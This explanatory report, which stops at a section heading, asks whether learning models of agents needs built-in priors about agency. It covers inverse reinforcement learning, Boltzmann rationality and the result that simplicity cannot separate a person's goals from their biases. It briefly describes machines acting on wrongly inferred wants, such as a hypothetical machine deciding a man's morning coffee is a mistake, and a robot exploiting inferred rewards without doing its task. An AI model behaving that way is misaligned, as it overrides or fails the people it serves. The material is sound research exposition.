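# Whether learning models of agents requires built-in priors about agency

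## What does the question mean, and what could count as built in?

Modelling an agent means watching a person, an animal or a machine to work out what it will do next or what its goal is. Developmental psychologists study how infants come to do this. Economists do it with records of what people choose, and engineers write programs that do it for robots and cars. In all these fields, some researchers hold that a learner must already have an idea of what an agent is before it can learn much from watching others. Others think the idea can itself be learned, either through a general capacity to find patterns or through the learner's own experience of acting. The disputed starting assumption is usually called a prior, which means whatever a learner assumes before it sees the data, whether someone has written the assumption down as probabilities or it follows from the way the learner is made.

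Here, an agent is a system whose behaviour makes more sense if an observer supposes that it pursues goals, given what it can perceive and do. People and hens both qualify, and an agent need not be conscious.

### A walker and two boxes

A walker is in a corridor with box A at the left end and box B at the right end. The walker wants what is in one of the boxes, and an observer watching from above does not know which.

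The walker's position is her state, usually written s, and a step to the left or right is an action, a. A policy, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, so "from the middle, step left nine times in ten" is part of a policy. A reward function, R, describes what she wants in numbers. It might assign 1 to arriving at box A and 0 to everything else. The planner, p, is the process, rational or flawed, that turns wants into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write the relation as p(R) = π and put all of the agent's biases into p. A walker who wants A but forgets which end it is at has the same reward function as one who wants A and remembers, but a different planner.

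Most of the mathematics uses a framework called a Markov decision process. It consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, the reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. In reinforcement learning, the learner finds a policy that collects a lot of reward by trial and error. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as finding the reward function that best explains an agent's policy or recorded behaviour, given the rest of the decision process. Its example is a self-driving car that needs some model of the driver alongside to merge into a congested freeway.

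Learning from demonstration, a broader term, means learning to perform a task from examples of another agent performing it, with or without inferring that agent's goal. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, treat it as another name for imitation learning and count IRL as one branch. They also separate data that include the demonstrator's actions from data that contain only a sequence of states. A log of the commands sent to the walker's legs would be the first kind, and a film of her walking would be the second, which is the only kind infants get.

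### Predicting, copying and inferring

An observer who only wants to predict where the walker will go can count her past choices. If she has gone left from the middle on 88 of the last 100 occasions, "left" is a good guess for the next one, and the observer need not consider the boxes. Economists call models like this, which summarise behaviour without inferring preferences, reduced-form models. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such models do not require anyone to be rational.

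Copying, too, can require few assumptions about goals. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, fits a policy to recorded pairs of states and actions, and it works the same way whether or not the demonstrator's actions were any good. But the copier needs actions in a form that its own body can carry out. It can easily get these from the log of commands if its body is like the demonstrator's, but if it has only the film, it has to work out which of its own commands would produce the movement on the screen.

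Inferring what the walker wants helps when the situation changes. Suppose someone swaps the boxes overnight. The observer who counted steps still predicts left, and the clone still walks left, but an observer who worked out that the walker wants box A now expects her to turn right. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, draws the same contrast using a driver. Cloning learns to turn right at one intersection, whereas IRL looks for features of the whole route that would explain the turn.

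For economists, the equivalent of the swapped boxes is an unprecedented policy change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest tax rates on new cars. That rate has hardly varied, so past data offer little evidence of what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car owners' preferences and used them to compute the effects of tax rates the country had never tried. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, using a model with 360 million parameters. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

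The gain depends on finding the right reward function, and behaviour is rarely enough to identify just one. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) states that even an observer who knows the expert's policy exactly cannot recover a unique reward, whichever of the usual models of behaviour the observer adopts. Reward functions that fit the old environment equally well can lead to different behaviour in a new one. So the claim that learners need priors about agents is much stronger when the task is inferring what an agent wants than when it is predicting the next step in a familiar corridor. The two tasks can overlap, because a predictor that had to handle thousands of corridors, with boxes in many different places, might do well only by tracking something like a goal.

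### Four candidates

"Built-in priors about agency" covers at least four different assumptions, and a learner could have any one of them without the others.

The most basic is the idea that behaviour comes from goals plus planning, or that a policy has the form p(R). A learner without this idea would treat the walker's steps like any other sequence, such as a week of rainfall figures. A learner with it would try to work out what each new agent wants and how it plans. The idea doesn't specify either of these, so particular facts, such as that people like boxes, need not be built in.

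A learner can think in terms of goals and still be wrong about how well people pursue them, so an assumption about how rationally people plan counts as a separate prior. An observer that assumes the walker plans perfectly will take every stumble to the right as proof that she wants B, while one that assumes she moves at random can't infer her goal from any number of steps. Most work on IRL assumes that behaviour is optimal or optimal with some noise. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot determine both a person's goals and how rationally she pursues them, even if the learner prefers simple explanations.

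The learner also has to work out which things to treat as agents, since the corridor may also contain a door swinging in the draught and a ball rolling along the floor. An innate cue would be a simple, unlearned detector of likely agents, responding, for example, to faces or to things that start moving by themselves. Robson and Kuhlmeier (2016), in *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, review two decades of work on goal attribution, which means treating a movement as aimed at a particular object, place or outcome. They find that infants appear to reserve it for animate things and animated figures. An innate cue need not include any notion of a goal. Even a crude one could help by directing the learner's attention to the right part of the scene.

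The last candidate is a mapping between self and other. The observer sees the walker's leg but feels her own, and she can't learn from the image alone that the two correspond. Psychologists and roboticists call this the correspondence problem. *Enactivism and neonatal imitation* gives the tongue as a hard case, since an infant who sees someone else's tongue cannot look at her own to compare. A built-in mapping between seen and felt movements would be a prior about other agents, but experience might also supply it, as in Cecilia Heyes's theory of associative sequence learning, in which the links come from seeing an action while performing it.

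These candidates probably differ greatly in size. A detector for face-like patterns is a much smaller thing to build into a brain or a program than a working model of how any agent would plan for any goal. Evidence that newborns have the detector would do little to show that they have the model.

### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

A learner that lacks all four still starts with some assumptions. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) explains that deductive logic does not guarantee any relationship between the data a learner has seen and the data it has not, so every prediction rests on some structural assumption. Machine learning researchers call this assumption an inductive bias, and the No Free Lunch theorems make the argument mathematically precise. All learning therefore requires priors, and the question for this report is whether those priors have to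 be about agents.

It is harder than it sounds to tell what a learner's priors are about. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard definition of inductive bias as every factor other than the data that influences the solution a network finds. The most obvious factor is the architecture. A convolutional network prioritises relations between neighbouring parts of an image and treats a shape the same way wherever it appears, while a plain multilayer network makes neither assumption. The format of the data and the network's initial weights also matter.

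Bencomo and colleagues tested how far those starting weights can make up for the design. They applied meta-learning to 430 models from four families of architecture. Meta-learning trains a network on many related tasks until its starting weights (and, in their version, its learning rates) suit new tasks of the same kind. In one experiment, the networks had to learn a simple concept, such as a particular combination of colour and shape, from five labelled examples. Starting from random weights, they reached between 63.5 and 73.4 percent accuracy after 200 training steps, depending on the architecture and on whether the objects came as pictures or as strings of bits. After meta-learning, they reached between 82.3 and 85.8 percent after a single step. Meta-learning therefore provided most of the benefit that a well-chosen design would otherwise provide, although all the architectures still generalised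 badly to problems far from the ones they had trained on.

Researchers can also use this route on purpose. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023) describes how to do this by writing the desired prior as a probability distribution over tasks, drawing many tasks from it, and having a network meta-learn from them. This puts the prior in the network's weights without changing its architecture.

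A network trained on millions of films of people walking up to things and picking them up will bring something like an expectation of goals to the corridor, although no engineer put it there. Whether that expectation is "built in" depends on whether one starts counting before or after that training. If the films were ordinary footage, the network is evidence that general learning can produce the expectation. If someone generated the films with a program that gives each figure a goal and a planner, the idea of an agent came in through the training data, and the network's success is much weaker evidence about learning from scratch.

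### The Boltzmann formula

The assumption about rationality has a standard mathematical form, and it is worth going through slowly because so much else depends on it:

P(a|s) ∝ exp(β Q(s,a))

P(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, so the formula describes a policy. Q(s,a) is the value of taking that action in that state, meaning the immediate reward plus the discounted rewards that can follow if the agent acts well from then on. The exponential function, exp, turns differences in value into ratios of probability. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities that add up to 1, one calculates exp(β Q(s,a)) for every available action and divides each result by the total. The number β, which *Human irrationality* (2021) calls the rationality constant, represents how rational the agent is. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows without limit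 it always takes the best action.

Researchers call an agent that fits the formula Boltzmann-rational. It makes mistakes, but mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives one justification for the formula. If we know only that an agent's choices come, on average, within some fixed margin of the best available reward, the Boltzmann distribution is the one that adds the least information beyond that. A wider margin means a lower β.

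Rawat and Rust explain that economists reached the same formula from a different assumption. In their account, the agent always chooses what it most prefers, but its preferences include momentary shocks that the observer cannot see, so its choices only look random from the outside. The shocks must follow a particular bell-like distribution to produce the formula. Since models of perfect and imperfect agents can therefore make identical predictions, a good fit between the formula and somebody's behaviour does not show that the person makes mistakes. The formula is still commonly used. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) applies it to an agent that is still learning what brings reward.

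In the corridor example, a step towards the box the walker wants has value 1, a step away has value 0, and β is 2. The observer starts out thinking the two boxes are equally likely to be the goal. The walker then takes one step to the left.

If she wants A, the probability of that step is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)), which is 7.39 / 8.39, or about 0.88. If she wants B, a step to the left is the worse choice and has the remaining probability of 0.12. To get from these numbers to a belief about her goal, the observer uses Bayes' rule:

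P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

Half of 0.88 is 0.44 and half of 0.12 is 0.06, so A now has 0.44 out of a total of 0.50, which makes it 88 percent likely. A second step to the left multiplies the odds by 7.39 again, to about 55 to 1, which makes A 98 percent likely. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) explains that this calculation is usually called inverse planning because planning goes from a goal to a plan, and here the observer goes from a piece of the plan back to the goal.

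Two steps are very little data for that much confidence. Most of it came from what the observer assumed.

The observer's confidence depends on the assumed β. With β at 0.5, the same two steps would make A only 73 percent likely, and with β at 0 the observer would stay at 50 percent however many steps the walker took. With β at 5, a single step would give 99 percent. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds in simulations that assuming a high β makes the inference confident, but also wrong when the person is less rational than assumed. A low β is the safer guess. The size of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the values. If the right step were worth 2 and β were 1, the walker would behave in exactly the same way.

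The starting odds and the list of goals also mattered. An observer who began by thinking B nine times as likely as A would put A at 45 percent after one step and 86 percent after two. Because the observer considered only the two boxes as goals, a walker who was just pacing during a phone call would have been judged 98 percent likely to want A. The list of available actions is also an assumption. Jeon and colleagues warn that with demonstrations the observer usually has to guess what else the person could have done, and may guess wrong. If a locked gate had blocked the way to the right, the walker would have taken both steps whatever she wanted, and the observer would have learned nothing from them about her goal.

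The jump from 88 to 98 percent also depended on a less obvious assumption, that the walker's mistakes are independent of each other. Suppose that she wants B and wrongly believes it is at the left end. Her second step then repeats the same mistake and adds hardly any evidence, but the formula gives it full weight. People's errors are often systematic in this way. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) proposes a replacement for the formula for this reason, and observes that if Boltzmann rationality cannot explain what people do when their reward is known, it cannot be used to recover the right reward when their reward is unknown.

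The observer also assumed that the thing in the corridor was an agent. If it were a ball rolling down a floor that slopes to the left, the same calculation would give a 98 percent probability, after two short stretches of rolling, that the ball wants box A.

This simple calculation therefore used three of the four candidates: goals plus planning, a degree of rationality, and a decision about what counts as an agent. It did not use the mapping between self and other, but only because the example gave the observer the values 1 and 0 along with the actions. A real learner has to find out that walking towards a thing is a good way of getting it, and it might learn this from having walked towards things itself.

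### Where people stand

Three positions recur in the literature, and they can be combined. For example, a learner might be born with a face detector and learn everything else.

Nativists think the essentials are there from the start. In *Précis of What Babies Know*, Spelke (2024) holds that infants have core knowledge of agents, a system that works from birth and represents actions as goal-directed, efficient and causal. She suggests that this system may simulate how an agent would act efficiently towards a valued goal, which is similar to the calculation in the corridor example. In *Core Knowledge*, Spelke and Kinzler (2007) contrast this view with the idea of a single general-purpose learning system.

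Other psychologists believe that we understand other people through our own actions. In Andrew Meltzoff's version, as described in *Neonatal Imitation*, the infant recognises that another person is "like me" and infers that this person has the kinds of mental states she has. Robson and Kuhlmeier find good evidence that practising an action helps infants to see its goal, but they also point to cases where infants attribute goals to actions they could not have practised, such as those of non-human agents.

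The third position is that general learning suffices, given enough of the right data. The most developed case for it is about language. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) argues that networks trained on strings of text have learned the kinds of hierarchical structure that linguists describe, without being given parsed sentences. Applying this argument to agents is an analogy. The No Free Lunch theorems imply that a learner needs some biases, so defenders of this position can claim only that those biases need not be about agents.

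## Can goals be inferred without assuming how the agent plans?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, with proofs for most of the steps, that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to infer what people want from what they do, even with unlimited data. This preference is a very general bias that assumes nothing about agents. If it were enough, the case for built-in priors about agency would be much weaker.

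Their observer knows the environment and the person's policy exactly, so it has nothing left to learn from watching her. It does not know her planner p or her reward function R, which here gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π, and the observer has to choose among the compatible pairs.

### Every goal fits every behaviour

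The first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is some planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. In the corridor, a walker who goes left could want box A, box B or the fire extinguisher, as long as her way of planning always leads her to walk left.

A robot may have to act on its guess about what a person wants. Its regret is the difference between the reward it could have earned for her with the best policy and the reward it actually earns. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Everitt and colleagues, who studied robots that receive a corrupted reward signal, to show that for any policy the robot picks, some reward function compatible with the person's behavior makes its regret at least half the largest regret possible.

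As Armstrong and Mindermann say themselves, this result is not very surprising, because it is another No Free Lunch theorem. A preference for simplicity usually helps a learner solve this kind of problem. For example, after 2, 4, 6, 8 we expect 10 because the rule that gives 10 is simple. Their more important argument is that this preference does not solve the problem of inferring an agent's goals.

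### Simple explanations that are no use

They measure a pair's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the pair. They then construct three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy.

The first uses a greedy planner, which takes whichever action brings the most immediate reward. Its reward function gives 1 to the action the person actually takes in each state and 0 to every other action. On this account she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does, including every mistake.

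The second reverses both parts. The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function gives −1 to whatever she does, so she always does what she dislikes.

In the third, she wants nothing. The reward function is zero everywhere, and the planner is the indifferent one from the proof above, which returns π for any reward function.

All three are nearly as simple as any explanation could be. Take any compatible pair (p, R), including the true one. A program that outputs the pair needs only one more instruction, "apply p to R", to output the policy. So the policy cannot be much more complex than the pair:

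K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a small constant

In the other direction, a few lines of code turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs:

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + a small constant

Together these mean that the degenerate pairs are at most a small constant more complex than the simplest compatible pair, so a preference for simple explanations gives a learner no reason to reject them.

The true pair is probably a good deal more complex, because it has to record which of a person's actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct account of those people would need the size of the effect for each product and a standard for calling the effect a mistake.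 These standards vary between cultures, within a culture and even from one conversation to the next. The greater complexity of the true pair remains a conjecture, and proving it would require a formal definition of a reasonable account of a person, which would come close to solving the whole problem.

Another of their results does not depend on the conjecture. Given any compatible pair (p, R), define −p as the planner that flips the sign of every reward before planning. Then (−p, −R) is also compatible, because the two flips cancel out. The flips add very little code, so explaining a person's behavior with the true reward function is almost exactly as complex as explaining it with the opposite one. A robot therefore can't rely on simplicity to tell whether it is helping the person or doing the reverse.

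These results assume a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as "flip the sign" are short. Someone could design a language in which the string "0" stands for the true pair and every other pair has a long description, but that would build the answer into the language. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, because the indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the three pairs above, but it still allows mixtures that use one of them in half the states and another in the rest.

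One conference reviewer noted that the regret result in Armstrong and Mindermann's submitted draft was largely Everitt and colleagues' theorem in a new setting, and that the draft assumed the complexity of the true pair without justifying it. The reviewer found the authors' reply on the second point convincing and raised the score. Another reviewer complained that the paper was about human irrationality but involved no humans. None of these objections affects the result about opposite rewards, which matters most for the question of built-in priors.

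### The corridor again, with one thing unknown

In the corridor, the observer used the Boltzmann formula with β = 2 and was 98 percent sure after two steps that the walker wanted box A. It assumed that β was positive. A negative β makes worse actions more likely, so a walker with β = −2 steps away from the box she wants 88 percent of the time.

Suppose the observer does not know the sign. It considers 2 and −2 equally likely, whichever box she wants. She takes a step to the left, towards A:

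P(left | wants A) = ½ × 0.88 + ½ × 0.12 = 0.5

P(left | wants B) = ½ × 0.12 + ½ × 0.88 = 0.5

The step is equally likely whether she wants A or B, so the probability of A stays at one half. After n steps to the left, both likelihoods equal ½ × (0.88ⁿ + 0.12ⁿ), so the probability is still one half however large n is. The observer soon becomes almost certain that she either wants A and goes towards it or wants B and goes away from it, but it can't tell which. It still predicts her next step as well as before.

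Swapping the boxes overnight would not distinguish the walker who wants A from the one who wants only B but runs from it, because both would now go right. A third box, C, would distinguish them, because the second walker has no reason to prefer A to C. But she might instead hate A and reliably do whatever takes her to it, and then in every possible building she would behave like the walker who wants A.

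Observing an agent in more environments helps if the observer already knows the agent's planner. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that if the environments differ enough in where actions lead, the inferred reward will carry over to new ones, even if the observer has not identified it fully. If the planner is unknown, extra environments only lengthen the policy, which now covers what the agent does in each of them. The degenerate pairs of planner and reward fit the longer policy as well as they fit the shorter one.

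Now give the observer a prior probability q that β is positive. After n steps to the left, the probability that she wants A is

(q × 0.88ⁿ + (1 − q) × 0.12ⁿ) / (0.88ⁿ + 0.12ⁿ)

With q at 0.99, this gives 87 percent after one step and 97 percent after two. As n grows, the probability approaches q but never exceeds it, so the observer can never become surer that she wants A than it was at the start that people go towards what they want. This belief is a prior about agents, and her steps provide no evidence for or against it.

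Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an observer who knows the whole policy of a Boltzmann-rational agent can assume any positive β and still rank all possible policies correctly by how well they serve the agent. The size of β mattered so much in the original example because the observer had seen only two steps. They also proved that an observer using the Boltzmann model can find the right optimal policies for any agent that, in every state, takes the best actions most often and every other action at least occasionally. Such an agent can still be very irrational. Both results require the observer to know the environment and the discount factor exactly.

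### What the argument leaves open

The theorem doesn't limit prediction, since its observer can already predict the person perfectly. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post that defends the argument, draws an analogy to a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. Using the wrong theory of gravity would do no harm here, because both make the same predictions. But a machine that acts on the wrong theory of what a person wants may do her serious harm, even if that theory predicts her behavior just as well as the right one. A commenter on the post imagines a machine that decides a man drinks his morning coffee by mistake and would rather not have it. Another machine might decide that his mistake is never having tried heroin.

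In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans give a case in which the right answer is less obvious. Bob is a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment existed. One theory is that he values smoking, and another is that he doesn't but is addicted. Both theories predict his behaviour in a huge range of imaginary situations, so even unlimited data of this kind would not lead a standard IRL algorithm to his true values. People do choose between the theories, and Steinhardt and Evans think people draw on their experience of addiction and their understanding of others' values to do so.

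Evidence other than behaviour could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls. She wants either to win the money or to flatter her opponent Bob by letting him win, and for this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites. She must think her hand is better if she wants the money, or that Bob's is better if she wants to flatter him. Someone who could read her mind as a program might see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's confident manner, and so infer which she wanted. But that requires knowing which part of the program represents the cards, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain. The theorem would still apply if someone asked Alice what she wanted, because her answer is also an action that a planner produces.

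The theorem applies to human observers too, yet people constantly judge what others want and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share priors, beyond simplicity, that they have not learned from observation. This is the most direct argument for built-in priors about agency in the mathematical literature, but it works only if "observation" means watching what other people do. A person may also have some idea of what she wants when she acts, which gives her examples where she knows both the behaviour and the reward. The theorem does not cover a learner with such examples. It shows that the assumption linking wants to actions must come from somewhere other than the observed agent's behaviour, but not that the learner must be born with it.

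### The cost of assuming the wrong planner

Most IRL methods avoid the theorem by assuming a planner, usually a perfect or a Boltzmann-rational one, but people are neither. Steinhardt and Evans simulated the consequences of this mismatch for a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious paper. She cares about the paper but puts it off until the last day.

Two models were fitted to her behaviour. The first assumed she was optimal apart from random noise. A rational person who wanted the paper done would do it on the first day, so after six days of waiting the model made it very probable that finishing was worth less to her than the effort. When she finally did the work, the model attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returned roughly to where it had started. The second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to costs and rewards that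 are close at hand. It never gave a high probability to her not caring. It estimated her reward, noise and discounting together from the same nine days, so goals and planning can be inferred jointly when the list of candidate planners is short and includes one close to the truth. The theorem applies when the list includes every possible planner.

They also explain why checking a model's predictions may not expose the error. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve a goal on the hundredth. A model that represents her as enjoying boring tasks predicts her behavior correctly 99 percent of the time. A model that represents her plan but gets a few details wrong could easily score lower. The first model's mistake shows only when a shortcut to the goal appears and she takes it.

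*Human irrationality* reports simulations in which wrongly treating biased agents as Boltzmann-rational harmed goal inference far more than the biases themselves did. One simulated agent could see only a few steps ahead, so it went to a nearby reward without noticing a better one further off. An observer who assumed the agent was Boltzmann-rational would conclude that the distant reward could not be much better.

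No model of human planning will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model affects the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports one discouraging result and one encouraging one. It measures the gap between the real person and the observer's model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The discouraging result applies to continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. However small the allowed gap, there is a possible person within it whose most likely actions are exactly those in the data, but whose reward is inferred with a squared error more than half the largest possible. Such a person would be strange, though, because she would be biased only at the exact actions recorded, as if she liked turning the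 wheel 10 degrees but avoided 10.01.

The encouraging result rules out such people by assuming that the policies are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further will not bring her back to vanilla. Under that assumption,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average D

where c measures how strongly the assumption holds. Halving the error in the human model then halves the bound on the error in the reward. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that breaks the assumption, but in their experiments many natural biases satisfied it. Small errors in the model did not produce large errors in the reward, either in simple grid environments or in a Lunar Lander game, where they also used demonstrations from real people.

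Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are less hopeful. They object to measuring error as the numerical distance between reward functions, because a reward function whose values are all tiny is close to its negative, even though the two rank policies in reverse order. Their own measure runs from 0 to 1 and compares how two reward functions rank policies. By this measure, an observer who assumes a very slightly wrong discount factor can infer a reward function 0.5 away from the true one, which is about as far as an unrelated reward function would be.

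If every state s is assigned a number Φ(s), then adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ doesn't change the behavior of an agent with discount factor γ, because the additions cancel along any path except for a fixed amount at the start. An observer that assumes γ = 0.94 therefore can't tell whether the reward includes them. If the true discount factor is 0.95, they no longer cancel, and each arrival at s′ adds a net −0.01 × Φ(s′). A state with Φ = 1,000 then carries a false penalty of 10 on every visit, even if none of the true rewards is larger than 1. However close the two discount factors are, a large enough Φ produces the same effect.

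This is a worst case, and it gives no reason to think that a real algorithm would choose such an odd reward function. Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the possible reward functions could exclude such cases, provided the true one stays in. But this restriction is another prior, about what agents want. How much the problem matters also depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a longer synthesis of their results, that a false reward function does no harm in imitation if it helps the learner to copy well. The reward function has to be right when the aim is to find out what someone wants.

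Some researchers respond by writing more realistic planners. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) builds limits on attention into its model of the person. It also cites evidence that machines trained only with other machines, without any model of human biases, perform poorly with people, especially on cooperative tasks. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that earlier attempts to model human error still assume a policy that stays fixed over time. It drops this assumption and places conditions on its learning agent that are weaker than noisy optimality.

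### Learning the planner from data

The alternative is to let the learner find out how people plan. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how few assumptions this would need. They knew from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that it would need some.

The planner was a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the repeated calculation that a standard planning program uses to compute the value of each location. It takes a map and a reward function as input and outputs a policy. Because the network is differentiable, training can adjust either the network or the rewards, holding the other fixed, until the policies match the demonstrator's.

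Both of their algorithms assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. Each then adds one further assumption:

- Algorithm 1 assumes that the learner knows what the demonstrator wanted in some of the tasks. It trains the planner on those and then uses it to infer the rewards in the others.
- Algorithm 2 has no known rewards and assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It first trains the planner to copy simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the real demonstrations.

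The demonstrators were simulated agents moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One agent was optimal and five were biased. Two of the biased agents were hyperbolic discounters. The naive one did not foresee that a smaller reward on the way would tempt it to stop, and the sophisticated one took a longer and riskier route to avoid the temptation. The myopic agent planned only a few steps ahead. The overconfident agent overestimated the chance that its moves would go as intended, and the underconfident one underestimated it. Shah and colleagues also made a version of each of the six with Boltzmann noise, for a total of twelve demonstrators.

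Each algorithm had 8,000 demonstrations. Algorithm 1 used 7,000 of them, with their rewards, to train the planner, and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same network to imitate either an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational agent, then kept the network fixed while inferring rewards. The score is the reward an optimal planner would collect by pursuing the inferred goals, as a percentage of the most it could collect.

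| How the learner models the demonstrator | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes it is optimal | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Assumes it is Boltzmann-rational | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Algorithm 1 | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Algorithm 2 | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Algorithm 2 without the optimal start | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Exact near-optimal planner instead of a network | 96 | 48 | 72 |

Across all twelve agents, the two learned planners averaged 89.5 and 86.4 percent of the reward, compared with 67.0 percent for assuming optimality and 79.7 percent for assuming Boltzmann rationality. Each fixed assumption did well when it was roughly true but could fail badly otherwise. Assuming optimality recovered only 8.5 percent of the reward from the agent that departed from optimality only through Boltzmann noise.

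Shah and colleagues were still fairly pessimistic, because the network was an imprecise planner. An exact planning calculation recovered 98.1 percent of the reward from the optimal demonstrator, about ten percentage points more than either learned planner. They concluded that this imprecision lost more reward than learning the biases gained. That is true for the demonstrators without noise, but the exact calculation did much worse than either learned planner when the demonstrators were noisy. Real people are noisy, so the case for learning is better than Shah and colleagues suggest in their summary.

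The fifth row of the table illustrates the theorem. When Algorithm 2 started from random weights, with no push towards optimality, it recovered 2.6 percent of the available reward. The figure was the same for every demonstrator, which suggests that the inferred rewards were unrelated to the demonstrators' behaviour. Yet this version was the best at prediction. In new grids with the walls moved, it predicted the actions of the noise-free demonstrators with 63 to 73 percent accuracy, compared with 56 to 64 percent for the full Algorithm 2. It had found a planner and rewards that together fitted the behaviour very well, but the rewards did not show what the demonstrators wanted.

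### Learning from behaviour with known goals

Even Shah and colleagues' network had the idea of planning built in, because its layers were designed to work out values from rewards. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, removed that too. They trained ordinary networks on examples of behaviour paired with the true rewards. The system takes a set of recorded movements, summarises them, and predicts the reward of any state the user asks about. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and true rewards. No part of the design refers to planning or rationality.

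With 5,000 examples, this system scored close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' grids for every kind of demonstrator, and it matched or beat Algorithm 1 in every condition. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that it does better because it never has to learn a planner and then run it backwards. They also proved that the method makes the best possible use of observed behaviour, given enough data, a sufficiently flexible network, and new behaviour from the same source as the training examples.

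Their other experiments used a simulated robot arm, with 1,280 training tasks, 100 demonstrations of each and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. In one, the demonstrator only reached towards the place where an object should go and never picked anything up. A second robot trained on the rewards the system inferred from these gestures scored 0.82, where 1 means the object reached its goal and 0 means it got no closer. It scored 0.90 when trained on the true rewards. Standard imitation methods scored zero or less, as one would expect, since the demonstrations contained no successful action to imitate.

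Another set of demonstrators consistently reached for the wrong place. In the most extreme version, the arm went to the mirror image of the goal. This resembles the walker with a negative β, whose wants an observer could never determine from her steps. Schwarzer and colleagues' system handled such demonstrators well, and better than very noisy ones, because a consistent reversal loses no information once the learner knows about it. The system could detect the reversal only because it had labels as well as behaviour.

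The method needs a lot of labelled data for harder tasks. In one test, where the robot had to pick up and place an object, cutting the training tasks from 1,280 to 80 reduced the score from 0.78 to 0.50. When the labelled states did not cover everywhere the robot might go, the system sometimes inferred rewards that the robot could exploit without doing the task. All the demonstrators were programs, so the experiments do not show how well the method would work with people, whose true rewards nobody can look up.

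A learner can therefore do without built-in assumptions about how agents plan if it is given other agents' goals in enough cases. In these experiments, the simulator supplied those goals. An infant has no such source, and the only goals it might know without inferring them are its own.

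## How could an observer learn about others from its own actions?

An infant who reaches for a rattle doesn't have to infer from her movements that she wants it. To use what she knows about her own reaching to understand someone else's, she first has to connect the two, which look and feel quite different.

### The face one cannot see

*Faces and Voices Processing in Human and Primate Brains* explains that an imitator can solve the correspondence problem only if it has associations that turn what it sees or hears into a matching sequence of movements. Scientists still disagree about where these associations come from.

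Matching one's own movements to other people's is harder for some parts of the body than for others. Catmur, Walsh and Heyes (2007), in *Sensorimotor Learning Configures the Human Mirror System*, call hand movements perceptually transparent, because they look similar whether one makes them or watches them. An infant sees much the same thing when she closes her fist as when her mother does. Facial expressions are opaque, because the infant feels her own smile but only sees her mother's. So if newborns can copy faces before they could have learned the match, some of it must be innate. For this reason, psychologists have debated for almost fifty years whether babies copy people who stick out their tongues.

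### Learning the links

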